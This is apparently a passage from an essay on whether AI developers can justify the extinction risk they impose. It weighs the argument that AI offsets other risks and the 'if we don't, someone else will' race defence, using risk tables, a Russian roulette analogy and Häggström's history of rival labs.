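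A related defence is that AI will reduce other dangers, such as pandemics or war. Suppose humanity faces a 5% risk of extinction from other causes, and AI would cut that to 2% while adding a separate 2% risk of its own. The total would fall to just under 4%, making everyone safer. This would be a strong justification to each person, because the same people who face the new risk would escape the old one. Driverless taxis have a similar justification, except to groups like the road workers. For frontier models, though, all three numbers are guesses, and a company would find it even harder to show how much risk its models remove than how much they add.

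### "If we don't, someone else will"

A developer might also say that its rivals will build dangerous AI even if it doesn't. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous models. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become more dangerous.

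How much risk a company adds depends on what we compare its conduct with. Suppose five similar companies are racing to build advanced AI, and the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone is 10%.

| Comparison | Chance of catastrophe | Difference from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One company stops and the other four continue | 9.8% | 0.2 percentage points |
| All five stop | 1% | 9 percentage points |

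Each company can say that it adds only 0.2 percentage points of risk. Those shares add up to one point, but the companies have together created nine, so nobody would answer for the other eight. A risk of 0.2 points is not small either. It is a 1 in 500 chance of death for every person on Earth, the same as the yearly risk to plant A's neighbours, and amounts to 16 million expected deaths.

The defence works better if rivals would fully replace whatever a company held back. People would then face the same danger without the company, so by definition it would impose no risk on them. But suppose two men stand over the sleeper, and each will play Russian roulette on him if the other doesn't. The sleeper faces a one-in-six chance of death either way, yet hardly anyone would conclude that the man who pulls the trigger owes him no justification. When someone else would otherwise have done the same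 wrong, we should compare the risk the sleeper faced with the risk he would have faced if both men had left him alone.

Anthropic's argument is stronger than this, because Anthropic claims that taking part makes people safer. Suppose the first man will load one bullet, the second would load three, and only one of them will play. The sleeper has reason to hope it is the first. But the first man can justify himself this way only if he really can't stop the second man, uses fewer bullets, and doesn't provoke him into playing sooner.

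The last condition is a particular problem for AI companies. Häggström describes how DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit, how distrust of DeepMind helped produce OpenAI, and how distrust of OpenAI led to Anthropic and xAI. Each group may have sincerely believed that it would be the careful one, and each gave the others another competitor to beat. He warns that such motives explain the groups' actions but don't automatically excuse them.

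A company that relies on this defence also has a reason to support limits that bind its rivals, since it says their conduct prevents it from stopping. Häggström wants strict regulation in the United States, followed soon by binding international agreements. If such limits were in force and the company still wanted to go ahead, it would have to justify the whole risk without mentioning its competitors.
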